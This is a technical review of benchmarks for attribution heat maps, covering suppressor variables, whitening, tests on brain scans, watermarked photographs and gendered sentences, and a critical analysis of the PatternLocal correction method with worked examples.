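For Wilming and colleagues' two-feature problem, the study also derived the best classifier after each transformation. Only partial regression gave the suppressor a weight of zero. The paint example shows why, if the paint has a variance of 1 and the room light a variance of 4. The figures come from simple arithmetic, and the weights are those that recover the paint's shade exactly from the new features.

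| Transformation | New paint feature | New wall feature | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | (1, −1) |
| Sphering | $0.83x_1 - 0.55x_2$ | $0.97x_2 - 0.55x_1$ | (0.83, −0.55) |
| Cholesky, paint first | $0.45x_1$ | $1.12x_2 - 0.89x_1$ | (0.45, −0.89) |
| Cholesky, wall first | $x_1 - x_2$ | $0.5x_2$ | (1, 0) |
| Partial regression | $x_1 - x_2$ | $x_2 - 0.8x_1$ | (1, 0) |

With partial regression, the new paint feature is $x_1 - x_2$, which is the original model. The wall reading has moved from the model into the preprocessing, where the map can't show it. If someone hangs a poster behind the samples, the predictions go wrong as before, but the map now highlights only the paint. The new wall feature also has a different meaning, because it equals 0.2 times the room light minus 0.8 times the paint's shade. It is therefore strongly related to the target, although the model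 doesn't use it.

Before sphering, the wall's weight is the same size as the paint's, and afterwards it is two thirds as large. Since the new features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the weights and the pattern now coincide. The new wall feature contains some of the signal, so its weight is a false positive only if a reader mistakes the feature for the original wall reading.

The result of Cholesky whitening depends on the order of the features. The suppressor gets twice the weight of the paint if the paint comes first and no weight if the wall comes first. The study's appendix also gives a non-zero weight for the reversed order, but its formula seems to leave the class averages in the old order. Clark and colleagues tested only one order of the 64 pixels, and there are far too many to try them all.

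The ranking from the two-feature problem reverses on the images. Averaged over all tasks and attribution methods, sphering, symmetric orthogonalisation and optimal signal preservation helped most. They brought precision (the proportion of the highest-scoring pixels that belong to the shape) and the EMD score almost back to their levels for white noise. Cholesky whitening and partial regression sometimes helped, but less. Clark and colleagues expected partial regression to stop working well with more features, because each new feature then depends on a combination of all the others. In an image, the other pixels include the rest of the shape, so the regression can remove signal along with background.

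These averages conceal large differences between attribution methods and between networks. For Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP, importance that had been scattered across the image became more concentrated on the shapes. Across all sixteen methods, symmetric orthogonalisation raised many scores, but not consistently, and the ranking of the methods stayed roughly the same. Clark and colleagues suggest that whitening may be less effective in the non-linear tasks because it removes only linear relations between pixels.

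Whitening also changes what the map explains. The researchers trained new models on the transformed images, requiring at least 80% accuracy each time, so an improved map describes a new model with new inputs. A hospital could not use whitening to better explain a classifier it already has. It would have to retrain on transformed scans, and anyone reading the resulting map would need to remember that each pixel now contains a little of many others.

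## Tests on brain scans, photographs and text

Heat maps are easy to score on images of tetrominoes against noise, but people use them on very different data. Four further studies built known answers into brain scans, photographs and English sentences. They test the earlier findings on new material, but Haufe co-authored all four, so they aren't an independent check.

### Lesions drawn into healthy scans

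Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, used brain scans of about 1,000 healthy adults aged 22 to 37. They drew three to five pale spots into each slice of a scan, at random places inside the brain. The spots imitate white matter hyperintensities, bright patches that doctors associate with ageing and degenerative brain disease. All the spots in a slice are either round or irregular, and the network has to decide which. Roundness compares a spot's area $A$ with that of a circle with the same perimeter $p$:

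$$\frac{4\pi A}{p^2}.$$

This is 1 for a circle, above 0.8 for the round spots and below 0.4 for the irregular ones.

The pixels inside the spots are the ground-truth explanation. For a slice with $n$ such pixels, a map's score is the proportion of its $n$ highest-valued pixels that lie inside a spot. The brain tissue shows through the spots, so the tissue around them is a possible suppressor, like the smoothed background around the tetrominoes.

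Few hospitals have enough labelled scans to train a large network from scratch, so developers often start with one already trained on another task. Oliveira and colleagues tested whether this earlier task affects the explanations. They used two versions of VGG-16, one trained to classify ImageNet photographs and the other to tell men's brains from women's on slices without spots. They then retrained each version to recognise the spots, using five degrees of retraining that ranged from the first block of layers to the whole network. They applied seven attribution methods, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeConvNet, all with default settings.

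The networks pre-trained on photographs were consistently more accurate, but their maps were often worse. When only the first one or two blocks were retrained, the maps were worse for every method. DeConvNet did especially badly on these networks, and its highest scores formed a regular grid over the brain. Oliveira and colleagues suspect that these networks still contain representations of cats, dogs and other objects, which interfere with methods that work backwards through the layers.

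Networks with higher accuracy or more retraining usually had better maps. But when Oliveira and colleagues compared networks of similar accuracy, those that had started with brain scans had better maps for every method. A developer who picks the most accurate network may therefore not get the best explanations. The advantage of starting with brain scans might be smaller in a hospital, because in this study the scans for the earlier task came from the same research project as the test scans.

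On 2,371 slices that all the networks classified correctly, individual maps also ranged from very good to very poor, so a good average is little help to a doctor looking at a single patient's map.

One weakness of the scoring is that a map gets full marks for highlighting all the spots, whatever their shape, even though the network has to distinguish two shapes. A program that marked every pale spot would score well without explaining why the network answered "round" and not "irregular". The spots also stand out from the surrounding tissue, which may make them easy to highlight for reasons unrelated to the network's decision.

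### Unaltered scans with constructed targets

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, used scans of 45,760 people from the UK Biobank, a large health study. They constructed the prediction targets rather than adding anything to the images. One target comes from the volume of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. The raw volume varies with head size and age, so a network could estimate it from other parts of the brain. They therefore subtracted the part of the volume that measurements of other regions could predict, and trained a network to predict the remainder.

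To check that the information was in the caudate, the researchers erased the caudate from the images, and the network's predictions became almost worthless. They conclude that any importance the attribution method assigns outside the caudate must be an error.

This conclusion doesn't quite follow, for the same reason that the wall matters in the paint example. The caudate's volume is $v = c + g$, where $g$ is the part that other regions predict and $c$, the target, is the remainder. A network that measures $v$ can improve its prediction of $c$ by estimating $g$ from the rest of the brain and subtracting it. Those other regions would be suppressors, and erasing the caudate would still ruin the predictions, because $g$ alone is uncorrelated with $c$. Some importance outside the caudate could therefore be faithful to the network. But SmoothGrad assigned little importance there on the same networks,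 and gradients normally assign importance to suppressors, so the networks probably made only limited use of this correction.

Siegel and colleagues built three harder tasks as well:

- Two "artificial diseases" combine a high value in one region with a low value in another. The networks classified 80 to 83% of people correctly, although with about three healthy people per patient, always answering "healthy" would already achieve 75%.
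- For real white matter lesions, the network predicts the total amount, and a separate mask for each person shows where the lesions are.
- For age, nobody knows the right answer, so they compared the maps with 17 markers of ageing from earlier research.

As on the tetromino images, their main score is the share of importance that an explanation assigns to the correct region. This score comes from CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras, Osman and Samek for testing explanations of networks that answer questions about objects in synthetic images.

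SmoothGrad did well on all these tasks and was the best method at locating the real lesions. GradCAM produced blurred maps that often missed the target region. LRP with its usual settings highlighted large areas on both sides of the brain that were unrelated to the target. But on ImageNet photographs, LRP and GradCAM scored high and SmoothGrad scored lower.

LRP's basic form, which equals gradient times input in many networks, did well on the scans, so the problem seems to lie in the rules that developers added to improve its maps of photographs. Some of these rules discard or reduce negative contributions, and Siegel and colleagues suspect that they shift importance towards high-contrast borders, such as those of the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities. One such rule is the $z^+$-rule. Sixt and colleagues proved that its maps hardly depend on a network's upper layers. Such a map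 would show whatever is conspicuous, which is usually the main object in a photograph but may be a ventricle in a brain scan.

Siegel and colleagues attribute the reversal to the difference between photographs and brain scans, but the comparison also changed the task and the network. Most of the brain tasks required predicting a number, while ImageNet requires predicting a class, and the brain network worked in three dimensions. They acknowledge that the possible causes still need to be separated. Whatever the cause, the reversal shows that a method's success on photographs doesn't guarantee success on scans.

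The choice of explanation method can change a medical conclusion. Siegel and colleagues used LRP and SmoothGrad to explain one network's estimates of brain age for people with multiple sclerosis and for healthy people. The ventricles mattered more in the patients according to LRP, but less according to SmoothGrad. Siegel and colleagues say the two results cannot both be true. They could be, because the methods measure different things, but a neurologist who used the maps to judge which regions the network relies on to estimate age would reach opposite conclusions depending on the method.

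### A watermark with and without information

In one of the best-known successes of heat maps, LRP showed that a classifier that recognised horses was highlighting a photographer's watermark, which turned out to be much more common in one class than in the other. The network had learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the class in the training data but may fail elsewhere. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether the watermark would have appeared on the map anyway.

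They took 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and trained convolutional networks in three settings. In the confounded setting, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures have a translucent logo in the same place, so calling every marked picture a dog and every other picture a cat would be right 80% of the time. In the balanced setting, half the pictures of each animal have the logo, so it gives no information about the class. In the third, no pictures have it.

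The table shows the networks' AUROC, in per cent, for telling dogs from cats on each kind of test picture. A score of 50 is no better than guessing.

| Trained on | Confounded test pictures | Balanced test pictures | Unmarked test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92 | 79 | 86 |
| Balanced | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Unmarked | 85 | 87 | 90 |

The networks from the confounded setting relied on the watermark, since their score fell by 13 points when the watermark was no longer correlated with dogs. A useful heat map should therefore assign more importance to the watermark for these networks than for the others.

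Clark and colleagues made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without. They divided the average importance in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. For all five methods and all three settings, this ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it. The watermark's importance was highest for the networks that had never seen one in training.

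The next table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explains. The first column covers networks from all three settings, and each of the other two compares networks from two settings.

| Method | Watermark visible or not | Confounded or balanced training | Balanced or unmarked training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeConvNet | 45% | 2% | 33% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% | 13% |
| Gradient-based SHAP | 63% | 2% | 13% |
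| Basic LRP | 67% | 3% | 10% |
| LRP with separate weights for positive and negative contributions | 54% | 3% | 17% |
| Laplace edge detector | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Pixel values alone | 51% | 0% | 0% |

Whether the watermark was informative in training thus made very little difference. The 2 and 3% make the methods look slightly worse than they are, because the total includes the large gap between marked and unmarked pictures. A rough calculation from the published figures that excludes this gap gives 5 to 10%, which is still small. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied from picture to picture.

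### Brightness, novelty and the model

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect salience, or how strongly something stands out in the picture. To find out what makes the watermark stand out, they reversed the colour code so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures looked the same, and new networks trained on the reversed values were about as accurate. But basic LRP and gradient-based SHAP now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present. Integrated Gradients did the same, except in networks that had never seen a watermark. DeConvNet and the other form of LRP still gave the area more importance, which suggests they respond to edges more than to brightness.

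The reversal is easy to understand for methods that multiply by the input. If a linear model gives weight $w$ to a pixel with brightness 0.9, gradient times input gives the pixel a score of $0.9w$. With the reversed code, the pixel's value is 0.1 and the equivalent model has weight $-w$, so the score is $-0.1w$. Its size has fallen to a ninth, although the picture and the prediction are the same. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline behaves in the same way, because it compares the picture with a black one under the first code and a white one under the second.

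A second experiment changed the brightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. In the confounded setting, half the animal pictures were darker than normal and half the vehicle pictures were brighter. The networks relied heavily on this difference, and their AUROC fell from 97% to 64% on pictures in which brightness was unrelated to the class. Clark and colleagues measured how much importance each method assigned to brightness as opposed to hue and saturation. Four of the five methods assigned more importance to brightness in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, DeConvNet, assigned extra importance to brightness in both darkened and brightened pictures but, as a good explanation should, only for the networks that had learned to use it.

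Clark and colleagues overstate their evidence when they describe the maps as largely independent of the model. Networks trained without watermarks still reacted to them. Their AUROC fell from 90% on unmarked pictures to 85% on the confounded ones, where most marked pictures show dogs, so the watermark seems to have pushed the networks slightly towards "cat". Maps that highlight the watermark may therefore be partly faithful. A more direct test would measure how much adding the watermark to a picture changes each network's output, and compare that change with the importance the map gives the watermark.

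The measure also ignores signs. For a network trained in the confounded setting, the watermark should count as evidence for "dog", while for one trained in the balanced setting it should favour neither animal. Signed scores might show this difference even when total importance is the same. They were also more sensitive than absolute scores in Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests.

The experiment also didn't include the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, which did best on the brain scans. It tested one type of network, with the methods at their default settings. Clark and colleagues point out that they didn't control the information in the animals themselves, which may sometimes have received as much importance as the watermark.

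### Heat maps as shortcut detectors

Attribution to a salient feature is a different problem from attribution to a suppressor. A map that highlights the wall in the paint example is at least right about the model, but one that highlights a watermark because it's bright may be wrong about the model as well. In the watermark experiment, the watermark had less importance for networks from the balanced setting than for networks that had never seen one, whereas it should have had much more if suppression had been the main cause.

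A highlighted watermark is weak evidence of a shortcut, because it would probably be highlighted even if the network had learned nothing from it. The same may apply to medical images. A chest tube on an X-ray, for example, can reveal that a patient is already receiving treatment, and a network may use it as a shortcut to the diagnosis. But the tube also has sharp edges, so its appearance on a map doesn't establish that the network used it. The original discovery about the horse pictures was still correct, because the researchers also checked how the watermark was distributed between the classes.

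A confounder is a hidden common cause of a feature and the target, such as a photographer who marks all his pictures and mostly photographs dogs. Haufe and colleagues argue that a method can't identify confounding if it can't first tell suppressors from features that are related to the target. The networks from the balanced setting scored 89% on all three kinds of test picture, so a developer who mistook the watermark for a sign of confounding and forced them to ignore it would gain nothing and might make them worse.

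Once somebody suspects a feature, two tests can check it more directly than a heat map does. Counting how often the watermark appears in each class shows whether it is informative. Testing the network on pictures in which the watermark is no longer correlated with the class shows whether the network depends on it, and in this experiment that test clearly revealed the shortcut. A heat map can still suggest which features to check, but it is likely to pick out conspicuous ones and could miss a shortcut that blends into the background.

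### Gendered sentences

Words have no brightness, so text avoids one source of error found in photographs. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. The model has to classify each sentence by version. There are two data sets, both called GECO. In one, only the words for the subject change, so "She touches the heart of her aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his aunt". In the other, every gendered word changes, so "her aunt" becomes "his uncle". Nearly all the remaining words are the same in all three versions and so have no relation to the class.

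Most of the tests used BERT, an early language model already trained on a large amount of text. Wilming and colleagues retrained either its final classification layer alone, that layer and the embedding layer (which turns words into lists of numbers), or both of these and the attention layers (which combine information from different words). For comparison, they trained a small network with a single attention layer only on the GECO sentences. The retrained versions of BERT classified about 99% or more of the sentences correctly when all gendered words changed, and 90 to 99% when only those referring to the subject did.

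The score is again the proportion of importance on the correct features, which here are the gendered words that distinguish the versions. It depends partly on how many of these words a sentence has. In the example above, a map that gave all seven words equal importance would score 2/7 (0.29) if only "she" and "her" count, and 3/7 (0.43) if "aunt" counts too. Comparing a score with random scores is therefore more informative than looking at its size alone.

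Most methods stayed below 0.25 when only the subject's words changed, but many rose above it when all gendered words changed. On BERT, Integrated Gradients was consistently better than random scores and the other methods, and LIME and gradient-based SHAP were also among the best. LIME had failed on the tetromino images, probably because they have far more pixels than a sentence has words.

No method applied to BERT scored as high as a simple version of the pattern, the covariance between each word's frequency and the class. The covariance scored high for the same reason as on the 64-pixel benchmark, and it reveals nothing about BERT because it is calculated without the model.

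Explanations improved when Wilming and colleagues retrained BERT's embedding layer, even though accuracy was already close to 100% on the easier data set. Retraining the attention layers as well reduced the improvement. On the small network, almost all the methods did better, and gradient times input nearly matched the pattern. As with the brain scans, a network's earlier training affected its explanations in ways you couldn't see from its accuracy.

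Wilming and colleagues attribute the poorer maps to gender stereotypes that BERT had learned from its original training texts. BERT might, for example, treat "kitchen" as a sign of a female subject, although the word is equally common in all three versions. An attribution to "kitchen" would then count as a false positive even though it correctly exposed a bias in the model. The evidence is indirect, because the small network differs from BERT in size and depth as well as in its training texts. Attention layers also mix information between words, which may make it harder to assign importance to any one of them. Replacing "kitchen" with a neutral word and measuring the change in BERT's output would be a more direct test.

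Some words might also be suppressors. When only the subject's words change, "aunt" is unrelated to the class, but it can help the model determine whether "her" refers to the subject or to somebody else. The test would then count any importance assigned to "aunt" as a mistake, even if BERT needed the word to process the sentence correctly.

These results are only a rough guide to current language models, which are much larger than BERT and usually generate text instead of choosing among three labels. The brain-scan and watermark studies tested convolutional networks, so they don't show whether the results hold for current language models. Siegel and colleagues left out transformers, the type of network that includes BERT and most current language models, because of the computation required.

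## Correcting the explanation around one input: PatternLocal

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) presents PatternLocal, which applies the correction to a local surrogate of the model, such as the one LIME fits. This avoids relying on a single pattern for the whole model or a chain of patterns for its neurons, neither of which explains non-linear models reliably. Because the surrogate is linear, the covariance formula applies to it directly. The method can therefore explain any existing model without retraining it, but it needs access to training data.

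### The algorithm

Let $x_\star$ be the input to explain. PatternLocal works in four steps:

1. Choose a simplified description $h(x)$ of the inputs. For images, this can be the pixels themselves, patches of similar neighbouring pixels (superpixels), or a small number of pixel combinations that capture most of the variation.
2. Fit a linear surrogate with weights $w$ to the model near $x_\star$, using LIME, a gradient method or KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by a similar fit.
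3. Run the training examples through the surrogate to get $\tilde y = w^\top h(x)$ for each, and give each example a weight $\Pi(x)$ that shrinks with its distance from $x_\star$. The function $\Pi$ is called the kernel.
4. Find the vector $a$ that best reconstructs the features of the weighted examples from $\tilde y$. Its entries are the scores.

The last step minimises a weighted squared error plus a penalty $Q$ of strength $\lambda$:

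$$a = \arg\min_u\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\Pi(x)\,\lVert h(x) - u\,\tilde y\rVert^2\big] + \lambda\,Q(u).$$

If the penalty is the squared length of $u$, the solution is

$$a = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\Pi[h(x)\,\tilde y]}{\mathbb{E}_\Pi[\tilde y^2] + \lambda} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\Pi[h(x), \tilde y]}{\mathrm{Var}_\Pi[\tilde y] + \lambda},$$

where the subscript $\Pi$ marks averages that use the kernel weights. The second expression is the pattern formula for a model with one output, restricted to a neighbourhood. It equals the first only if the features and $\tilde y$ both average zero in that neighbourhood.

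LIME's altered copies show how the model responds to changes. But LIME alters the features independently of each other, so the copies contain no information about how the features vary together in real data. In the last two steps, PatternLocal gets that information from the training examples.

Gjølbye and colleagues regress the features on the surrogate's output rather than the true label, so that the explanation depends on the particular model. Regressing on the label would explain the task instead, and two networks trained on the same photographs would get the same map even if only one of them relied on a watermark.

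The link between PatternLocal's scores and the model is weaker than the paper's term for it, "model faithfulness", suggests. The scores show which features vary with the surrogate's output, but a feature can vary with the output without being used in the computation. The scores also leave out suppressors, even though the model uses them.

### The product example again

In the product model, the inputs are $(s_1 + d,\; s_2 - d,\; d)$ and the output is $s_1s_2$. At the input $(2,1,1)$ the gradient is $(2, 1, -1)$, so a surrogate with these weights has the output

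$$\tilde y = 2x_1 + x_2 - x_3 = 2s_1 + s_2,$$

apart from a constant. The distractor cancels out. If $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ all have variance 1, the correction gives

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 1\\ -1 & 2 & -1\\ 1 & -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2\\ 1\\ -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2\\ 1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The suppressor's score is now zero and the other two are unchanged. The suppressor's score is zero at every input, because its entry is the variance of $d$ times $(w_1 - w_2 + w_3)$, and that sum is zero for every gradient of this model. Unlike the global pattern, the result isn't blank, because the surrogate uses the same weights for all the data, so its output always rises with $x_1$.

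A fourth sensor that recorded $s_1$ alone would get a score of 2, the same as $x_1$, even if the model ignored it. And the suppressor's score is exactly zero only if the model cancels the distractor exactly. If a trained network had the local weights $(2, 1, -0.8)$, the corrected scores would be $(2.2, 0.8, 0.2)$. (These figures, and those in the next part, are plain arithmetic and not results from the paper.)

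### How wide the neighbourhood has to be

Gjølbye and colleagues state the result for any kernel whose weights depend only on distance. But their derivation uses the covariance matrix of the whole data set, which is correct only if the kernel is so wide that all the examples count about equally. With a narrower kernel, the covariance changes. For Gaussian data and a Gaussian kernel of width $h$, which gives an example at distance $r$ the weight $e^{-r^2/2h^2}$, the covariance matrix in the neighbourhood is

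$$\left(\Sigma_x^{-1} + \tfrac{1}{h^2}I\right)^{-1}.$$

With a width of 1, the corrected scores are proportional to $(0.92, 0.58, -0.17)$. The table gives the scores for several widths, scaled so that the first score is always 2.

| Kernel width | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.19 | −0.65 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.27 | −0.36 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.19 | −0.16 |
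| 5 | 2 | 1.05 | −0.04 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The standard deviations of the three inputs are between 1 and 1.4, so a kernel of width 1 covers much of the data, but it still gives the suppressor a score 18% the size of the largest. A very narrow kernel just returns the gradient. Within a small enough region, the data are spread almost evenly in all directions, so the features are nearly uncorrelated and the correction has almost no effect.

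A very wide kernel fails when the noise behaves differently in different parts of the data. Suppose two sensors record $x_1 = s + md$ and $x_2 = d$, where $m$ is 1 in half of the recordings and −1 in the other half, and a third input gives the model the value of $m$. The best model computes $x_1 - mx_2$, so for a recording with $m = 1$ the weights on the two sensors are $(1, -1)$. If $s$ and $d$ are uncorrelated and have variance 1, multiplying these weights by the covariance from recordings with $m = 1$ corrects them to $(1, 0)$. Over all recordings, the positive and negative correlations between the sensors cancel, so the corrected weights are $(2, -1)$ and the suppressor $x_2$ still has half the importance of the informative sensor $x_1$.

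So the kernel must be wide enough to include the correlations in the noise, but narrow enough that those correlations are the same everywhere within it. Some data sets may have no such width. Narrow kernels also contain too few samples. In a simulation of the product model with 2,500 samples, Gjølbye and colleagues found that PatternLocal reduced the suppressor's average score almost to zero, while LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient gave it substantial importance. With that many samples, on average fewer than one lies within 0.2 of the input $(2, 1, 1)$, so their kernel was presumably wide.

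The features also need to be centred within the neighbourhood, by subtracting their weighted average there. Subtracting the overall average isn't enough, because even after that, their average near $x_\star$ is close to $x_\star$ itself. Without local centring, a very narrow kernel gives scores proportional to the input, here $(2, 1, 1)$, whatever the surrogate's weights are. At a kernel width of 1, the scores are proportional to $(3.73, 1.15, 0.96)$, and the suppressor gets nearly as much as $x_2$. On images, a map computed this way would partly show the input and its nearest neighbours.

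The covariance formula applies to weights that multiply the feature values, but LIME and KernelSHAP usually fit their surrogates to zeros and ones that record which features are present. The coefficients then give the effect of switching a feature from its baseline to its actual value. For the product model, the Shapley values at $(2, 1, 1)$ are $(2, 0.5, -0.5)$, and multiplying these by the covariance matrix gives $(3, -0.5, 1)$, so the suppressor scores higher in absolute value than $x_2$. The correction works if we first divide each Shapley value by the feature's distance from its baseline, which gives $(1, 0.5, -0.5)$, a vector in the same direction as the gradient.

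### Results on tetrominoes

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on three of the four tetromino tasks (linear, XOR and moving shape), with white and smoothed noise but not photographs as backgrounds. They trained a fully connected and a convolutional network and explained only models with a test accuracy above 90%. They compared PatternLocal with LIME, the gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, gradient-based SHAP, Guided Backpropagation and two edge detectors. They did not include PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which had done best on XOR in the original benchmark.

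The earth mover's error and the importance mass error are the original benchmark's two scores subtracted from 1, so lower is better.

The main results are for the fully connected network, with single pixels as features. PatternLocal clearly beat all the other methods on XOR with both kinds of noise, and on the moving shapes with white noise. On moving shapes in smoothed noise, it was much better than the other attribution methods but comparable to or worse than the edge detectors. Edge detection had also done well on this task in the original benchmark.

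PatternLocal also worked well with other descriptions of the image. Superpixels made LIME's maps worse but not PatternLocal's. A low-rank description improved LIME's maps considerably and made PatternLocal's worse only in the hardest case, moving shapes in smoothed noise.

The best evidence that the correction deals with suppressors comes from another XOR experiment, which changes only the noise, unlike most comparisons in the original benchmark. Gjølbye and colleagues fixed the signal strength at $\alpha = 0.2$ and replaced white noise with smoothed noise in steps. As the share of smoothed noise grew, the other methods' errors rose while PatternLocal's stayed stable, so its lead over LIME widened.

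XOR is a favourable task for PatternLocal, though. The shapes never move, so one map suits every image, and the background has the same correlations throughout, so a wide kernel has no disadvantage.

The success on moving shapes in white noise is harder to explain. White noise has no correlations to correct, and few training images show the shape in the same place. If a shape can be at any pixel position, there are about 12,000 placements for each class, so an exact placement occurs only once or twice among the 36,000 training images. The nearest training images may be those whose shapes overlap the one being explained. Without local centring, their weighted average would show a bright patch in roughly the right place, regardless of what the network computes. Giving the surrogate random weights would test this. If the map still highlighted the shape, the success would depend little on the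 model.

### Results on artificial lesions

The second test used the brain scans with round or irregular artificial lesions, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. There were only 2,500 training slices for 16,384 pixels, so Gjølbye and colleagues divided each slice into superpixels before applying LIME and PatternLocal. The other methods scored single pixels. All the methods explained a convolutional network whose accuracy was above 90%.

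The table gives the average errors, first for the whole map and then for only the features that score above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. The last column includes the standard deviation across images.

| Method | Earth mover's error, all | Mass error, all | Earth mover's error, above 0.9 | Mass error, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 ± 0.057 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 ± 0.077 |
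| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 ± 0.008 |
| Sobel edge detector | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 ± 0.003 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 ± 0.428 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 ± 0.331 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.103 | 0.897 | 0.171 | 0.569 ± 0.422 |
| Gradient-based SHAP | 0.102 | 0.898 | 0.158 | 0.554 ± 0.422 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.167 | 0.803 ± 0.336 |

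Over the whole map, PatternLocal came eighth out of nine on both measures, ahead of only LIME. Its importance would have to move about 30 pixels on average to cover the lesions evenly, compared with 18 for Integrated Gradients. Both edge detectors beat it, although Gjølbye and colleagues say the detectors fail on the lesions because the lesions lack clear edges.

They argue that the whole-map comparison is unfair to superpixel methods, which spread moderate importance over many patches that a reader would ignore. They consider the cut-off at 0.9 more realistic. With that cut-off, PatternLocal has the lowest earth mover's error by a clear margin and selects an average of 2.5 superpixels per slice, compared with 4.5 for LIME.

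Even above the cut-off, 83% of PatternLocal's importance lies outside the lesions, compared with 54% for Integrated Gradients. PatternLocal ranks sixth on this measure, which is the more direct one for false positives. Integrated Gradients has a large spread because its strongest scores were almost entirely inside the lesions on some slices and almost entirely outside them on others. Gjølbye and colleagues treat this as a weakness, and a doctor would want to know which kind of slice she was looking at. But PatternLocal's small spread means that most of its importance was outside the lesions on nearly every slice.

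Superpixels explain part of this, since a patch that covers a lesion usually includes healthy tissue too. The cut-off has the opposite bias under the earth mover's error. It may leave a pixel method with only a few pixels, perhaps all inside one lesion. Such a map scores poorly even though it contains no false positives, because each slice has three to five lesions and the measure spreads importance over all of them. Two or three large patches cover more of the lesions.

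The comparison with LIME is fairer, because both methods used superpixels. Over the whole map, the correction made almost no difference. Above the cut-off, it nearly halved the earth mover's error and reduced the mass error from 98% to 83%. So the correction improved LIME's strongest scores on these scans, but the plain gradient methods often did better.

Gjølbye and colleagues conclude that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods" across both benchmarks, but their own results for the lesions contradict this. The abstract of the NeurIPS version makes the claim only for the tetrominoes, where it is nearly right if one leaves out the edge detectors. That version also tests the method on EEG recordings of people imagining movements and describes the explanations as physiologically plausible. However, nobody knows the correct map for such recordings, and one would expect any method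 that uses the covariance of brain signals to produce a plausible map, even if it revealed little about the classifier.

### Settings and data that a user needs

Gjølbye and colleagues chose each method's settings by comparing its maps with the correct answers. For every data set and signal strength, an automatic search tried 200 combinations and kept the one with the lowest earth mover's error on the validation images. They reported results on separate test images. These results show what a method can achieve with good settings, but a user with real scans has no correct answers to use in choosing them.

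The search also helped some methods more than others. PatternLocal had four adjustable settings: the width of LIME's neighbourhood, the width and shape of its own kernel, and the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$. LIME had one, and the gradient, DeepLIFT, Guided Backpropagation and the edge detectors had none. PatternLocal's advantage is slightly smaller than it looks, because in the closed form $\lambda$ only changes the denominator, which is the same for every feature. Changing $\lambda$ therefore only rescales the map, and both error measures ignore scale. For the same reason, this penalty can't stabilise the map when data are scarce, although that was its purpose. A penalty on absolute values can, because it sets small scores to zero.

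The kernel width matters most, because it determines how much of the correction takes effect. The search allowed widths from 0.5 to 30 for the tetrominoes and wider ones for the scans. On large images, distance may not be a good measure of which examples are relevant. The distance between two pure white-noise images of 4,096 pixels, for example, varies by only about 1% from pair to pair, so most kernels would give all the training images nearly equal weight.

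A hospital could draw artificial lesions into its own scans and choose the width that works best on them, though that width may not suit real lesions. An easier check is to compute the map for several widths and distrust any feature whose importance varies greatly between them.

According to Gjølbye and colleagues, the main limitation is that the method needs representative training data near each input, which privacy rules may make hard to get. The examples also have to be aligned, so that a given pixel or patch represents the same thing in all of them. Brain scans taken in a standard position roughly meet this requirement, but ordinary photographs don't, because a pixel that belongs to a dog in one picture may belong to the sky in the next. We can then learn little from the covariance between pixels about the noise around a particular dog.

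### Related work since 2025

*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (2025) extends patterns to another class of non-linear models. An additive model sums curved functions of single features, such as one curve for age and another for blood pressure. These curves can give importance to a suppressor, just as weights can, although many people consider additive models interpretable because each curve can be plotted. The paper's method, PatternGAM, replaces the curves with a separate generative model for each feature. It avoids having to choose a neighbourhood, but a purely additive model can't represent the product of two signals.

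For a classifier already in use, PatternLocal is more practical than the whitening that Clark and colleagues tried, because it doesn't require retraining.

No independent replication of PatternLocal seems to have appeared by October 2026. Haufe also co-authored both benchmarks, so the method and the definition of a correct answer come partly from the same researcher.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) questions judging features one at a time. It relates suppressors to collider bias, in which two independent causes become related once their common effect is known. In the paint example, the paint and the lamp are independent, but both affect the camera's reading on the sample. Once that reading is known, a brighter room implies darker paint, so the wall becomes informative about the paint. *cc-Shapley* argues that models depend on such interactions, which can create information that no single variable contains.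 A corrected map that leaves the wall blank omits this information.

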